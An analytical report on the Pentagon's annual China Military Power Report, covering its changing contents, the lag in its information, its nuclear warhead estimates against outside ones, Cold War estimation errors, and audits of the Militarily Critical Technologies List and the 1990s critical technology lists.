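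There was a good case for cutting. Some text in the 2024 edition was plainly left over from earlier ones. One passage refers readers to a special topic on Chinese views of information dominance, which the edition doesn't contain. Another says that China expects at least one of its Russian helicopter orders to be complete in 2022, although the edition was published in December 2024. Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s China report becomes more pastel*, an undated analysis of an earlier edition, said that new information was increasingly hard to find in the document, which had cost $97,000 to prepare.

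Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, presents the shorter edition as a concise review of new developments that avoids repeating earlier analysis. This makes it easier to read, but comparing editions over time depends on repetition. The paragraph that gives the size of the battle force, excluding the missile boats, is dull to anyone who read it the year before, but a later total is very hard to interpret without it.

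Special topics are short essays on subjects that the Pentagon chooses and changes from year to year. The three in 2024 covered corruption in the military, political training and Chinese ideas of "comprehensive national power". The three in 2025 covered emerging technology, methods of coercion and the pressure campaign against Taiwan.

Little published analysis covers the whole series. Beyond the Horizon, a think tank, compared the six editions from 2020 to 2025. It found that the Pentagon's emphasis moved from long-term modernization to readiness for war by 2027, and that Taiwan went from a possible flashpoint to the main planning scenario. Both findings are plausible and fit the 2025 executive summary. But the think tank compared themes and tone without a word count or stated rules for classifying passages, so another reader couldn't repeat the comparison to check the result. It also attributed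 the phrase "Xi's unstinting determination" to the 2024 edition, but the phrase appears to come from Erickson's commentary on that edition.

### Artificial intelligence

The Pentagon has written more, and more concretely, about AI in recent editions. The 2023 edition described AI as part of a Chinese concept called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. Erickson's extracts describe a network that would use big data and AI to quickly find weak points in the American military, so that Chinese forces could strike them together.

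By 2024, AI had spread across several chapters of the report. The Pentagon covered it in a section on what China calls "intelligentized" warfare, and again under influence operations. There it reported that Chinese military publications had argued in 2023 that large language models could help produce deepfakes and other synthetic media. The Pentagon thought such models might also make up for a shortage of staff who knew foreign languages and cultures. In the technology chapter, it wrote that China aimed to overtake the West in AI research and development by 2025 and to lead the world by 2030. It considered Chinese researchers world leaders in some applications, such as facial recognition, but still dependent on foreign tools for making advanced chips.

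The 2025 edition has a new heading for China's AI industry and a long passage on chips. The Department of Defense wrote that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and its parent firm had stockpiled about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. It also wrote that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain about two million components for its own AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The department was fairly skeptical about AI in weapons, and judged that the AI features China advertised with new systems at a 2024 air show were either aspirations or modest abilities for narrow tasks. The unmanned systems on offer generally still needed people to set fixed targets in advance, steer them remotely or supply extensive instructions.

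None of these figures repeats one from the 2024 technology chapter, so they don't yet form a series. The 2025 chapter gives the number of chips DeepSeek had stockpiled, but not whether that was more or less than a year earlier. It also doesn't return to China's goal of overtaking the West by 2025, although the Pentagon published the chapter in the last days of that year. Section 1202 doesn't require any countable fact about AI, so the Pentagon can choose new examples each time.

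### How old the information is

The Pentagon's 2023 edition covers events through the end of 2022 and came out on October 19, 2023, nine and a half months later. For the 2024 edition, the gap was about nine to eleven months. The preface to the 2025 edition does not state a cutoff date. That edition's lists of Chinese commanders were current as of December 31, 2024, almost a year before publication, while other entries run to May 2025.

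Some of those commanders were no longer in their posts when the lists appeared. The Pentagon named General Lin Xiangyang as head of the command responsible for Taiwan, although China had announced in October 2025 that it had expelled him from the party and the military. The list carried a date, so this wasn't an error, but a reader who missed the date would have been wrong about who held one of China's most important military posts.

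A stated cut-off date is only a rough guide to how current a figure is, since officials update some passages and not others. The 2024 edition includes a warhead estimate from mid-2024 and mentions a meeting from September 2024, but it also lists missile exports "as of 2021", so two numbers a few pages apart may describe different years.

A different kind of document can have a shorter lag. The March 2026 threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence used information up to March 14. It covers the whole world in much less detail, which probably makes it easier to clear for release.

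The delay is a bigger problem for the passages on AI. The Pentagon cited a DeepSeek paper from mid-2024 to show how Chinese companies were getting more out of weaker chips. That paper was about 18 months old when the report was published, and AI companies can replace their leading models several times in that period.

### The checklist and the authors' own choices

The statutory checklist has kept some subjects in the report when the Pentagon might have preferred to drop them. The law requires coverage of missiles and of the forces facing Taiwan, and the tables on both survived the 2025 cuts. The required account of military contacts has been informative even when there was little to report. In the 2024 edition, the entry for regular exchanges held in 2023 is "None", followed by the meetings China had refused.

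But the checklist hasn't kept the figures comparable, because the law requires the report to cover certain subjects without defining what to count. The Pentagon met its duty to cover Chinese forces with a ship total that excluded missile boats, a table that included them, and two counts of ICBM launchers.

Some of the most useful material covers subjects that the Pentagon chose itself. Corruption, which is not one of the checklist's thirteen topics, was a special topic of less than two pages in 2024 and a regular section of about five pages in 2025, after China had removed many senior officers. The Pentagon also chose to include valuable details within required topics. For example, the law requires the report to cover China's nuclear forces, but the Pentagon chose to publish how quickly China's satellites can detect a missile launch.

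The best-presented series in the 2025 edition is also in a special topic, the one on pressure against Taiwan. The Department of Defense printed the earlier years beside the new one:

| Year | Chinese military aircraft detected in Taiwan's air defense identification zone | Share of days with five to nine Chinese navy ships around Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 972 | Not given |
| 2022 | 1,733 | 27% |
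| 2023 | About 1,703 | 46% |
| 2024 | About 2,771 | About 75% |

Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft in the identification zone, which extends well beyond the island's own airspace. Better detection could explain part of the increase, but the Pentagon doesn't discuss that possibility. Still, a reader of this one edition can see that flights leveled off in 2023 while naval activity kept rising, without searching for older reports or wondering whether the counting method changed. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to print this table again.

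## Estimates and forecasts checked against later evidence

The Pentagon's China report makes many forecasts, but most have neither the quantity nor the date needed to check them against later events. The best exception is the number of China's nuclear warheads. The Pentagon has published estimates of it since 2020 and has forecast it for particular years.

Even there, China doesn't disclose its total, so the later evidence is either a newer Pentagon estimate or an outside one that draws partly on the Pentagon's. The Cold War offers firmer cases because the Soviet Union eventually revealed some of its secrets to foreigners. But people remember those cases largely because somebody was wrong, so the cases can't show how often official estimates fail.

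### China's nuclear warheads

| Edition | Estimated stockpile | Date of estimate | Forecast | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | Late 2019 | At least double within a decade | At least 20 |
| 2021 | No new estimate | None | Up to 700 by 2027; at least 1,000 by 2030 | 60 to 2027; 70 to 2030 |
| 2022 | Over 400 | End of 2021 or later | About 1,000 by 2030; about 1,500 by 2035 if the pace continued | 65 to 2030; then 100 |
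| 2023 | Over 500 | May 2023 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | 65 |
| 2024 | Over 600 | Mid-2024 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | 60 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | End of 2024 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | 65 |

The last column is a calculation, not a Pentagon figure. It treats "low 200s" as 220 and "low 600s" as 620, counts to the end of the target year, and rounds to the nearest five. For 2021, it starts from the previous year's estimate.

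In the executive summary of the 2020 edition, reproduced by the USC US-China Institute, the Pentagon projected that China's warhead stockpile would "at least double in size" over ten years. Two editions later, the Pentagon estimated that China had passed 400 warheads, so the stockpile had doubled in about two years. This growth didn't contradict the forecast, because "at least double" set only a minimum. But the forecast would have badly misled anyone who planned for a Chinese arsenal of 400 or 500 warheads in 2030.

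In its 2021 report, the Department of Defense wrote that China might have "up to 700" nuclear warheads by 2027. That is a maximum, so a smaller number wouldn't contradict the forecast. The nuclear chapter of the 2022 edition gives no figure for 2027.

From late 2019 to mid-2024, the estimates rose by about 85 warheads a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) puts the increase at about 100 a year since 2020. Every forecast for 2030 in the table needed slower growth than that. The Pentagon settled on 1,000 in 2021 and kept that number while its estimate of the existing stockpile almost tripled, so each new edition until 2024 implied less further growth than the one before. Extending the trend from mid-2024 would have given about 1,150 warheads by the end of 2030. The forecast of "over 1,000" is consistent with that total, but also with much larger ones, such as 2,000.

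Over shorter periods, the same three estimates can show growth either slowing or speeding up sharply, depending on dates that the Pentagon didn't always give. The 2022 edition covers events through 2021, but the Pentagon published it in November 2022 and wrote that the stockpile had "now" passed 400. If that estimate was for the end of 2021, China had been adding about 90 warheads a year and then slowed to about 70. If it was for November 2022, China had been adding about 60 a year and then added 100 in six months.

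#### What the first estimate left out

Part of the early increase may have come from a counting rule. When the 2020 edition appeared, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear arsenals using satellite images and other open sources, had its own estimate of 290 warheads for late 2019, about 70 more than the Pentagon's. The Federation's *The Pentagon's 2020 China Report* (2020) suggests that the Pentagon's figure might be lower because it covers only "operational" warheads. The Pentagon used that word in its detailed discussion but omitted it from the introduction and summary.

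The federation's estimate of 290 included warheads that it assumed China had already made for new missiles and for two submarines still being fitted out, as well as some old bombs for aircraft. Without those categories, the estimate would have been about 215, almost exactly the Pentagon's number.

If that explanation is right, dozens of warheads already existed in 2019, but the Pentagon didn't count them until the missiles and submarines entered service. The Pentagon listed both submarines as operational in its 2021 edition. The reported stockpile rose by about 180 between the 2020 and 2022 editions, although China might have built only about 110 of those warheads in that time. The federation offered this as a possibility and said that, if the Pentagon's number did cover every warhead, something about China's nuclear forces remained very confusing.

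The Pentagon's wording has kept changing. The 2021 forecast was for 700 "deliverable" warheads in 2027 but 1,000 "warheads" in 2030. In 2022 the Pentagon returned to "operational" warheads. These terms may all mean the same thing, but readers can't know unless the Pentagon defines them.

The federation's reading of the 2020 forecast also proved wrong. The federation calculated that even if the stockpile more than doubled in ten years, it would stay below 500 warheads, and welcomed the low figure because it might ease pressure for arms control talks with China. In 2021, researchers outside government found three new fields of missile silos in satellite images, and in 2023 the Pentagon's estimate passed 500. Both the federation and the Pentagon had underestimated how fast China would build.

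#### The reported slowdown

In December 2025 the Pentagon wrote that China's warhead stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024, "reflecting a slower rate of production". The previous edition's estimate of over 600 was for the middle of 2024, so the two estimates are only about six months apart, though many readers concluded from them that China had added almost nothing in a year. At the earlier pace, China would have added roughly 40 warheads in those six months and reached perhaps 650. The public evidence for a slowdown is therefore a shortfall of a few dozen warheads, based on two rounded numbers. The Pentagon may have better, classified evidence for its direct statement that production had slowed.

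Later outside estimates are consistent with a slowdown. *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the stockpile at 620 warheads in June 2026. If that figure still held in the middle of the year, China would need to add about 85 warheads a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, which is as fast as the stockpile grew between 2019 and 2024. The 2030 forecast could still come true, but only if production speeds up again.

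Plutonium production provides a partial check that doesn't require counting warheads. China can't currently make plutonium in large quantities, and Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that continued expansion will probably require more. China is building two reactors at Xiapu that could each produce enough for dozens of warheads a year. In the 2025 edition, the Pentagon reported that the first was probably still being tested. Korda, who works on the Federation of American Scientists' estimates, thought recent satellite images suggested it might already be running. Outsiders can observe a reactor much more easily than a warhead store, so the state of the Xiapu reactors may be better evidence about the 2030 forecast than the next stockpile estimate.

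#### The forecast that disappeared

Only the 2022 edition included the Pentagon's forecast that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035 if it kept up its pace. The Pentagon has neither repeated the forecast nor withdrawn it. Giselle Donnelly, who drafted the original China clause as a House committee aide, still gave the figure alongside the findings of the 2024 edition in The Bulwark's *China’s Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around*.

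In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command responsible for American nuclear weapons, told senators that China was likely to at least triple its stockpile by 2035. That would mean at least 1,800 warheads if the starting stockpile was 600, or at least 1,500, the same as the earlier forecast, if it was 500.

The Pentagon has been more open about its 2020 forecast. In 2021 it acknowledged that China was expanding its arsenal faster than it had projected, and it mentioned the forecast again in 2022 and 2025. It deserves some credit for this, since Section 1202 doesn't require it. But in 2025 it oddly compared the 2020 forecast with its newer forecast for 2030, when a comparison with the roughly 600 warheads China already had would have been more informative.

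### What outside analysts accepted and disputed

The Federation of American Scientists has broadly accepted the Pentagon's totals since 2023. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimated roughly 500 warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024*. They raised the figure to about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* and kept it there in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, published in July. Korda considers the forecast of 1,000 warheads by 2030 "increasingly plausible".

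The Pentagon, the federation and SIPRI could all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. The federation reached 500 and then 600, each about three months after the Pentagon did. SIPRI's estimates add little independent support because Kristensen and Korda also work on those.

Analysts can test individual claims more easily than totals. In the 2025 edition, the Pentagon wrote that China had probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles. Korda's team monitors the same silo fields with commercial satellites and hadn't found enough evidence to confirm this. Korda suggests that the Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted communications. That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders with no way to check the claim.

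Even a silo that holds a missile may not have a warhead, because China seems to keep most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. Kristensen (2026) estimates that about 34 warheads were on missiles in January 2026, with "considerable uncertainty".

In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) thinks the Pentagon's figures are far too low. Schneider, a former Pentagon official, is now at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favors a larger American arsenal. His best evidence is the Pentagon's record of underestimating China. General Cotton told the Senate in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". Schneider also finds it absurd that China would slow its production of warheads while it loads new silos and rebuilds the factories that make warhead parts.

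A temporary drop in production may be less absurd than Schneider thinks, since a country that is rebuilding its factories could easily produce less for a while and more afterward. He also cites estimates that China has enough material for 860 to almost 3,900 warheads, but having the material doesn't show that China has built them. He gets an increase of 70 armed silos by subtracting the federation's early 2025 estimate of 30 from the Pentagon's later figure of 100. Since the federation hasn't been able to confirm the 100, the difference is probably a disagreement between two observers rather than growth over time. Schneider suggests that Chinese disinformation or "deep state" analysis explains the Pentagon's numbers, but he offers no direct evidence for either.

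Schneider and Korda don't even agree on whether the Pentagon reported growth in China's intercontinental missile force between the 2024 and 2025 editions. Schneider writes that the number of launchers didn't change, while Korda writes that it grew by 50. They probably compared the new figure with different totals, because the 2024 edition gives both 550 and 500 without explaining the difference.

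Some officials have made much bolder forecasts than the China report. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that China might achieve nuclear parity within four or five years. The federation estimates the American stockpile at 3,700 warheads. China would have to add more than 600 a year to match it in five years, about seven times its pace between 2019 and 2024. Yeaw may have meant only weapons ready for use. That target would be much lower, but China has only a few dozen such weapons. Because "parity" can mean either, the forecast will be hard to check.

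Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, accepts that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 but questions whether China is racing for parity. He argues from Chinese sources that China's leaders have sized the force according to which country they considered the main adversary, first the Soviet Union and now the United States. The warhead series can't settle this, because a stockpile growing toward a fixed, sufficient level and one growing toward parity could both have passed 600 warheads in 2024.

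### The CIA doubles its estimate of the Soviet defense burden

In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defense spending from 6–8 percent of national output to 11–13 percent. Most of the increase came from a change in the prices the CIA used, not from growth in the Soviet armed forces or the discovery of forces it had missed.

CIA analysts did not believe the defense budget that the Soviet government published, so they made their own estimate. They counted the tanks, missiles, ships and soldiers, estimated what each cost, and added up the results. The counts came largely from satellites and were fairly good. Prices were much harder to find. For many weapons, the analysts worked out what it would cost to build them in the United States, then converted the dollars to rubles using assumptions about how efficient Soviet factories were.

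Suppose the Soviet army bought 1,000 tanks and analysts assumed that each cost 100,000 rubles. If they later learned that the real price was 200,000, their estimate of spending on tanks would double, even though the number of tanks had not changed. In the mid-1970s, new evidence on Soviet prices had much the same effect on estimates of the whole defense budget.

The new figure implied that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than the CIA had assumed, which was a weakness. But it also implied that Soviet leaders were willing to devote far more of their economy to the military, which could be a sign of determination. Readers who saw only that the percentage had doubled could easily conclude that the Soviet Union had begun a huge build-up. The Pentagon's estimate of Chinese spending fell between the last two editions of its report, and that change could mislead readers in the same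 way.

The CIA made another large correction in 1983. For several years it had reported that Soviet defense spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. It now concluded that growth had been only about 2 percent since 1976 and that weapons purchases had hardly increased. The CIA had taken about seven years to recognize the slowdown. The error was more serious than the one in prices because it concerned what the Soviet military was buying.

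Nobody has established the true level of Soviet defense spending even now. In 1989 the Soviet government announced a defense budget of 77.3 billion rubles, almost four times what it had admitted the year before but still far below the CIA's estimates. Soviet planners set prices by decree, so a ruble spent on a missile didn't measure the same thing as a ruble spent on bread. Some figures can therefore be hard to check even without secrecy, because the government itself may not know them.

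### The laser site at Sary Shagan

*Soviet Military Power*, the Pentagon's public series of the 1980s, was full of paintings of Soviet weapons and bases, because the Pentagon couldn't publish its secret photographs. One of the best known shows a research site at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, firing a laser beam into the sky. The text was more cautious, describing a research site that might have some ability to attack satellites and might later test weapons against missiles.

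In July 1989 the Soviet government let a group of American scientists, members of Congress and journalists visit. The most powerful laser they saw had an output of about 20 kilowatts, similar to that of an industrial laser for cutting or welding metal and roughly a hundredth that of the largest American military laser of the time. It might have been able to track a satellite or dazzle its sensors, but it couldn't have destroyed one.

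The Americans saw only what their hosts chose to show them, so the visit alone couldn't rule out that the real weapon was somewhere else. Later accounts by Russian engineers make that unlikely. They describe a program that began in the 1960s to shoot down incoming warheads and never produced a laser strong enough to do it. The Pentagon had therefore correctly identified the site's purpose but greatly overrated what it could do.

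Part of the explanation is that satellite photographs can show a building's size, its power supply and the dome on its roof, but not the strength of a laser beam. The visible features reflected the Soviet Union's ambitions for the site. A painting then left out any doubt the analysts had, because an artist can't easily draw "some ability to attack satellites" and has to show the laser either firing or not.

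The Pentagon's error at Sary Shagan was an overestimate, but its 2020 warhead forecast was far too low. The CIA underestimated the Soviet defense burden and later overestimated its growth. Some critics accuse American intelligence of inflating threats, while Schneider quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who accuses it of "threat deflation". These cases don't show a constant bias in either direction, so readers can't correct the estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction.

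### Counting weapons and judging the ability to fight

Even an accurate count of China's weapons wouldn't show how well its forces could use them. China hasn't fought a war since 1979. Donnelly complains that the 2024 edition raises this question without answering it. She writes that the Pentagon lists the number, size and apparent complexity of Chinese exercises but doesn't judge how realistic they are.

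Counts of activity have the same limitation as counts of equipment. The Pentagon reported that China launched more than 250 ballistic missiles in 2020 and about 135 in 2021, mostly for tests and training. The number fell by almost half, but a reader can't tell from these counts whether the crews became less skilled, needed less practice or had finished a series of tests.

Donnelly's complaint is a little too sweeping, because the Pentagon does make some judgments about competence. In the 2022 edition, it wrote that China's ability to carry out joint operations (combining its army, navy, air force and missile forces) far from its coast "remains in its infancy". In the 2025 edition, according to Erickson, it judged that Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland, but that China would struggle to coordinate them among its services at short notice.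 These judgments are valuable, but they are scattered and have no fixed scale, so nobody can plot them from year to year like the warhead numbers.

The fullest recent attempt to fill the gap is *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It argues that equipment does "not directly translate into military effectiveness". The paper draws on interviews with military personnel and officials from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan, many of whom had encountered Chinese forces at sea, in the air or on land.

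Several of the weaknesses they found wouldn't appear in a table of forces. Chinese units have both a military commander and a political officer, who could disagree or slow each other down in combat. China's forces may also have trouble finding and hitting targets they haven't planned for. And China has removed many of its senior commanders, and it's unclear whether their replacements are better officers or only more loyal.

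Other weaknesses involve equipment that the tables do list. CSIS calls submarine warfare, including hunting enemy submarines, an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy, yet readers might see the Pentagon's count of 60 Chinese submarines as a strength.

The study has limits. It was meant to balance a literature that its authors think dwells on China's strengths, so they were looking for weaknesses. Most of the people they interviewed are anonymous and serve countries that see China as a rival or a threat. These people have seen Chinese forces only in peacetime, when a captain who sails badly near a foreign ship may be inexperienced, cautious or following orders. The study still calls China a "formidable military challenge" and notes that every military, including the American one, would have serious problems in a war between major powers.

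Doubts about the Chinese military's ability aren't new, and some come from China itself. Blasko (2019), a retired American officer, testified to a congressional commission that official Chinese military newspapers regularly carried leaders' complaints about their own forces' ability to fight and command. He found that the complaints had become more frequent under Xi Jinping. They are useful evidence because an army seldom gains by publicizing its faults, but Chinese leaders may exaggerate those faults to push officers to train harder.

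In *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness*, Heath (2025) goes further than CSIS. He argues that the Chinese military exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power and isn't preparing for war, and he considers its ability to turn equipment into fighting strength "far from proven". The Pentagon reads the military's motive very differently, writing in 2025 that China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Both could be partly right, since an army can serve the Party first and still train hard for a war over Taiwan.

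Corruption can make the counts misleading. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that corruption had contributed to faulty lids on some Chinese missile silos, so a silo that looks complete from above may not work. CSIS also cites falsified training certificates and invented maintenance records. If those are common, Chinese commanders don't know the true state of their own units, and American analysts who obtain the same records would be misled too.

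## What auditors found in technology lists and weapon cost reports

Government auditors examined the Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL) three times between 2006 and 2016 and found that the export officials for whom Congress had created the list were not using it. The Pentagon's weapon cost reports also had a serious flaw, because rebaselining could hide a program's cost growth. Congress fixed much of this problem in 2006.

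### How the Pentagon compiled the list

Congress required the Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL) in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which governed exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The Secretary of Defense had to identify American technologies whose export would significantly advance another country's military systems. The Secretary of Commerce then considered them for the Commerce Control List of goods and technologies subject to export controls. The MCTL did not legally bind exporters, and Commerce could decline to control an item the Pentagon had listed.

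The law directed the Pentagon's attention mainly to know-how. Learning to build an advanced engine helps a country more than buying one, because it can then make enough engines to equip an air force. According to GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006), the department had to consider design and manufacturing knowledge, key production and test equipment, goods that came with sophisticated operating or maintenance knowledge, and equipment that would reveal how an American weapon was designed or made. A Pentagon advisory board had argued for this emphasis in 1976, according to *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment* by the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), a research group.

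The Pentagon published the first list in 1980 and hired the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, to maintain it. The institute divided the work among 20 groups, each responsible for one field, such as aeronautics or information security. The members were volunteers from government, industry and universities, and the institute instructed them to reach a consensus on what was critical.

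They produced data sheets, more than 500 of them by the time of GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013). Each sheet described one technology and gave the parameter values at which it became militarily critical. For a laser, a group might choose power output and then decide how much power made it critical. License officers needed that number to tell a laser for cutting sheet metal from one for damaging a satellite.

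Choosing that number was the hardest part of the work, and the groups had no common test for it. GAO learned from the people who ran the groups that one chair defined "militarily critical" for everyone, while others relied on individual members' judgment. Two sections of the same list could therefore be based on different standards. The groups also struggled to recruit experts. Some of those they selected, including Pentagon employees, took part only informally or were too busy to take part.

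### The 2006 audit

The program aimed to update every section at least once every four years, or about five sections a year. It completed one update in fiscal year 2004 and four in 2005. By April 2006, nine of the 20 sections, including those on weapons, communications and biological warfare, had gone ten years without an update.

Old thresholds caused practical problems in fast-moving fields. The chair of the electronics group acknowledged that the MCTL still listed microprocessors as critical at levels that Commerce no longer controlled. An official who followed the list would have tried to restrict chips that American companies could already export freely.

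To catch such errors, the Pentagon sent draft updates to 20 of its own offices for validation before publishing them. GAO interviewed officials at 19 of those offices. Eight said they or their organizations lacked the expertise to judge whether the lists were complete or accurate. Five received the drafts but never commented. Reviewers weren't sure whether to check the thresholds or to decide whether a technology needed export controls, and the program didn't tell them what had changed since the previous version.

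Program officials assumed that an office agreed if it didn't reply within 30 days. They then told the auditors that the process was working well because reviewers seldom commented. Many reports go through a similar review, with drafts circulating among offices that have other work to do. If silence counts as approval, a record that 20 offices approved a document is weak evidence that they agreed with it.

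The intended readers had mostly stopped using the MCTL. The Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon's export control office, didn't use it for license decisions or for American proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. The Commerce Department relied on that office's judgment instead. In 1996 the Air Force told its staff that they could use the list only as a desk reference or dictionary, not to inform export decisions or determine how important a technology was. That instruction was still in effect ten years later.

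Other parts of the Pentagon had made their own lists. Its industrial policy office identified more than 1,400 critical technologies in a series of studies completed in 2005, using a different definition of "critical". The export control office kept a "Top Ten" of emerging technologies. The MCTL program also produced a second list, for technologies still under development, but officials at the Office of Naval Research had never heard of it.

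Lack of detail was a problem as well as age. By 1982, only two years after the first list appeared, the departments of Commerce and State and private industry had complained that it wasn't specific enough for daily use. The list could hardly have been badly out of date by then. Officials who review a license application need to know whether a particular machine, sold to a particular buyer, would help a foreign military. They can learn that from a survey of all military technology only if it is extremely detailed.

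### Twice the money, still few readers

In fiscal year 2007, the Pentagon responded to the 2006 audit by doubling the program's budget from about $2 million to $4 million, which program officials considered enough. It added a search engine and began updating the old sections, finishing 15 of the 20 in 2009. In October 2008 it issued an instruction for every section to be updated every two years and for the export control office to consult the list when processing license requests.

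GAO's page tracking the 2006 audit lists all seven recommendations as "Closed – Implemented". GAO closed them because of actions the Pentagon had taken, such as consulting users, issuing the instruction and raising the budget. It cited no evidence that export officials had started to use the list.

In 2013, GAO found that the Pentagon's export control office still didn't consult the Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL), despite the department's own instruction. The office had 50 engineers and an informal network of experts in the military, industry and research laboratories, and it trusted their knowledge of rapidly changing technology over any reference work. Officials at Commerce and State said the suspension of updates to the list in 2011 hadn't hindered their work.

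An official from the MCTL program defended the list on different grounds. The official argued that if experts decide informally what is critical, the Pentagon has no record of their decisions to analyze later, and nobody can be sure that another group of experts would decide the same way. This is a good argument for a written standard, but it is weakened by the fact that the working groups did not agree on what "critical" meant.

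The MCTL did have some real users, though Congress hadn't had them in mind in 1979:

- The Pentagon's anti-tamper office, which tries to stop adversaries from copying captured or exported weapons, had built the list into a tool for deciding which components need protection.
- Managers of a database on weapon programs used the list's categories to group similar technologies, so that two programs wouldn't protect the same component differently.
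- The Defense Security Service, which works against industrial espionage, used the list to classify the technologies that foreign agents were seeking.

These users wanted different levels of detail from the list. The espionage analysts were content with broad descriptions. The anti-tamper officials wanted exact thresholds, but thought a list with enough detail would have to be classified. Commerce officials likewise thought a more useful version might have to be partly secret. A list precise enough for the most demanding users therefore probably could not be published safely.

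### How the list ended

The Pentagon stopped updating the MCTL in 2011 and disbanded the working groups. Officials blamed a lack of funding, and the program received only $1.49 million in fiscal year 2012. But they had stopped the work before the cut took effect, because they expected less funding and chose not to begin new updates. They also took the public version offline that year and put a notice on the restricted version that it was no longer meant to support decisions about technology.

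The program had little money and no working groups, but it updated one section, on space systems, in 2012. Officials were deciding whether to move certain satellite components from the list of controlled weapons to the less restrictive Commerce list, and the Pentagon needed the update for a report to Congress on the risks.

The list remained a legal requirement after the list itself had ended. The 1979 act had lapsed in 2001, but presidents kept its provisions in force through yearly notices. In July 2015 the Pentagon asked for the next notice to leave out the list requirement. The Department of Commerce objected that officials would have to repeat the request every year, which could complicate renewal of the whole act. The President renewed the act without the exemption.

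A year later the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DOD Inspector General (2016), judged the MCTL ineffective and warned that people might still be making decisions from "dated and potentially inaccurate information". Pentagon managers replied that they were canceling the 2008 instruction. They don't seem to have done so promptly, because a version of that instruction, Department of Defense's *The Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL)* (2008), contains changes dated October 15, 2018. The department kept formal rules for maintaining the abandoned list for more than seven years after its last regular updates.

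In August 2018, Congress repealed most of the 1979 act through the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, which also required the Secretary of Defense to maintain a new list of critical programs, technologies, manufacturing capabilities and research areas. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* soon urged the Pentagon to finish its plans for communicating the results, which the makers of the old list had also found difficult to do.

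### The critical technologies reports of the 1990s

Around 1990 Congress ordered two other series of reports on critical technologies, both much shorter and broader than the MCTL. In March 1989 the Pentagon named 22 technologies as most essential to the quality of American weapons. One was biotechnology, which Air Force Magazine (1989) described as the "systematic application of biology for end use in military engineering or medicine". That description covers a whole branch of science, so it gave budget officials little help in choosing between research projects. GAO's *Defense Technology Base* says the third annual plan, in May 1991, had 21 technologies.

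Congress wanted to know how much the Pentagon was spending on each technology, and in hearings the department couldn't give a detailed answer. The Department of Defense (1991) added a section on funding to its third plan. But GAO's audit report *Defense Industrial Base* (1992) found that the military services and defense agencies had used different methods to gather such figures. If, for example, the Army counted the full budget of any project that involved superconductors, while the Navy counted only the part spent on superconductors themselves, the combined total would measure neither the projects' full budgets nor the spending on superconductors.

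The Pentagon also hadn't collected figures for actual spending or for what contractors invested from their own research funds, and it hadn't asked the services to connect their funding to the plan's technical goals. Congress could see that a technology was on the list and that money was going to something with the same name, but not whether the spending was helping to meet those goals.

The other series began with Senator Jeff Bingaman, who wanted the White House science office to identify technologies that deserved federal investment. Issues in Science and Technology's *What's Next for Technology Policy?* describes how a plan for defense investment turned into a search for the technologies behind commercial competitiveness. American firms were then losing ground to Japanese ones in microelectronics and robotics. In November 1989 Congress set up a panel to report every two years on up to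 30 technologies essential to national security or economic prosperity.

Few technologies fall clearly outside that definition, and the methods changed with every edition. The National Academies' *Understanding Trends in Science and Technology Critical to US Prosperity* describes how the work steadily shifted from the White House to the RAND Corporation, a research organization.

| Edition | Who prepared it | What is known of its method or content |
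|---|---|---|
| 1991 | White House science office and panel | First list |
| 1993 | White House science office, with background research by RAND | Second list |
| 1995 | White House science office and RAND | 27 technology areas in seven categories, each compared with Europe and Japan |
| 1998 | RAND, with little White House involvement | Interviews with managers from 39 firms; five broad sectors |

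The 1995 edition rated the American position in each area on a scale from lagging to leading. Later editions could have repeated those ratings to show where the country was gaining or losing ground. Instead, as a deliberate experiment, RAND replaced the list with interviews. Popper (1998) explains in *Critical Technologies* that the administration wanted to hear from the companies that owned and used most of the technology. The aim was sensible, but readers of the new edition couldn't tell whether any of the 27 ratings had changed.

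The interviews helped explain why the lists were so broad. When executives were first asked which technologies were critical to their own companies, software and microelectronics were among the most common answers. When they answered again as technically informed members of the public, energy, the environment and the life sciences became much more prominent. Their answers changed because a technology is critical only for some purpose, and the purpose had changed. *New Forces at Work* (Popper, Wagner and Larson, 1998) proposed replacing the periodic list with a continuing exchange among government, industry and universities, but Popper acknowledged that earlier efforts had failed because such an exchange was hard to sustain in practice.

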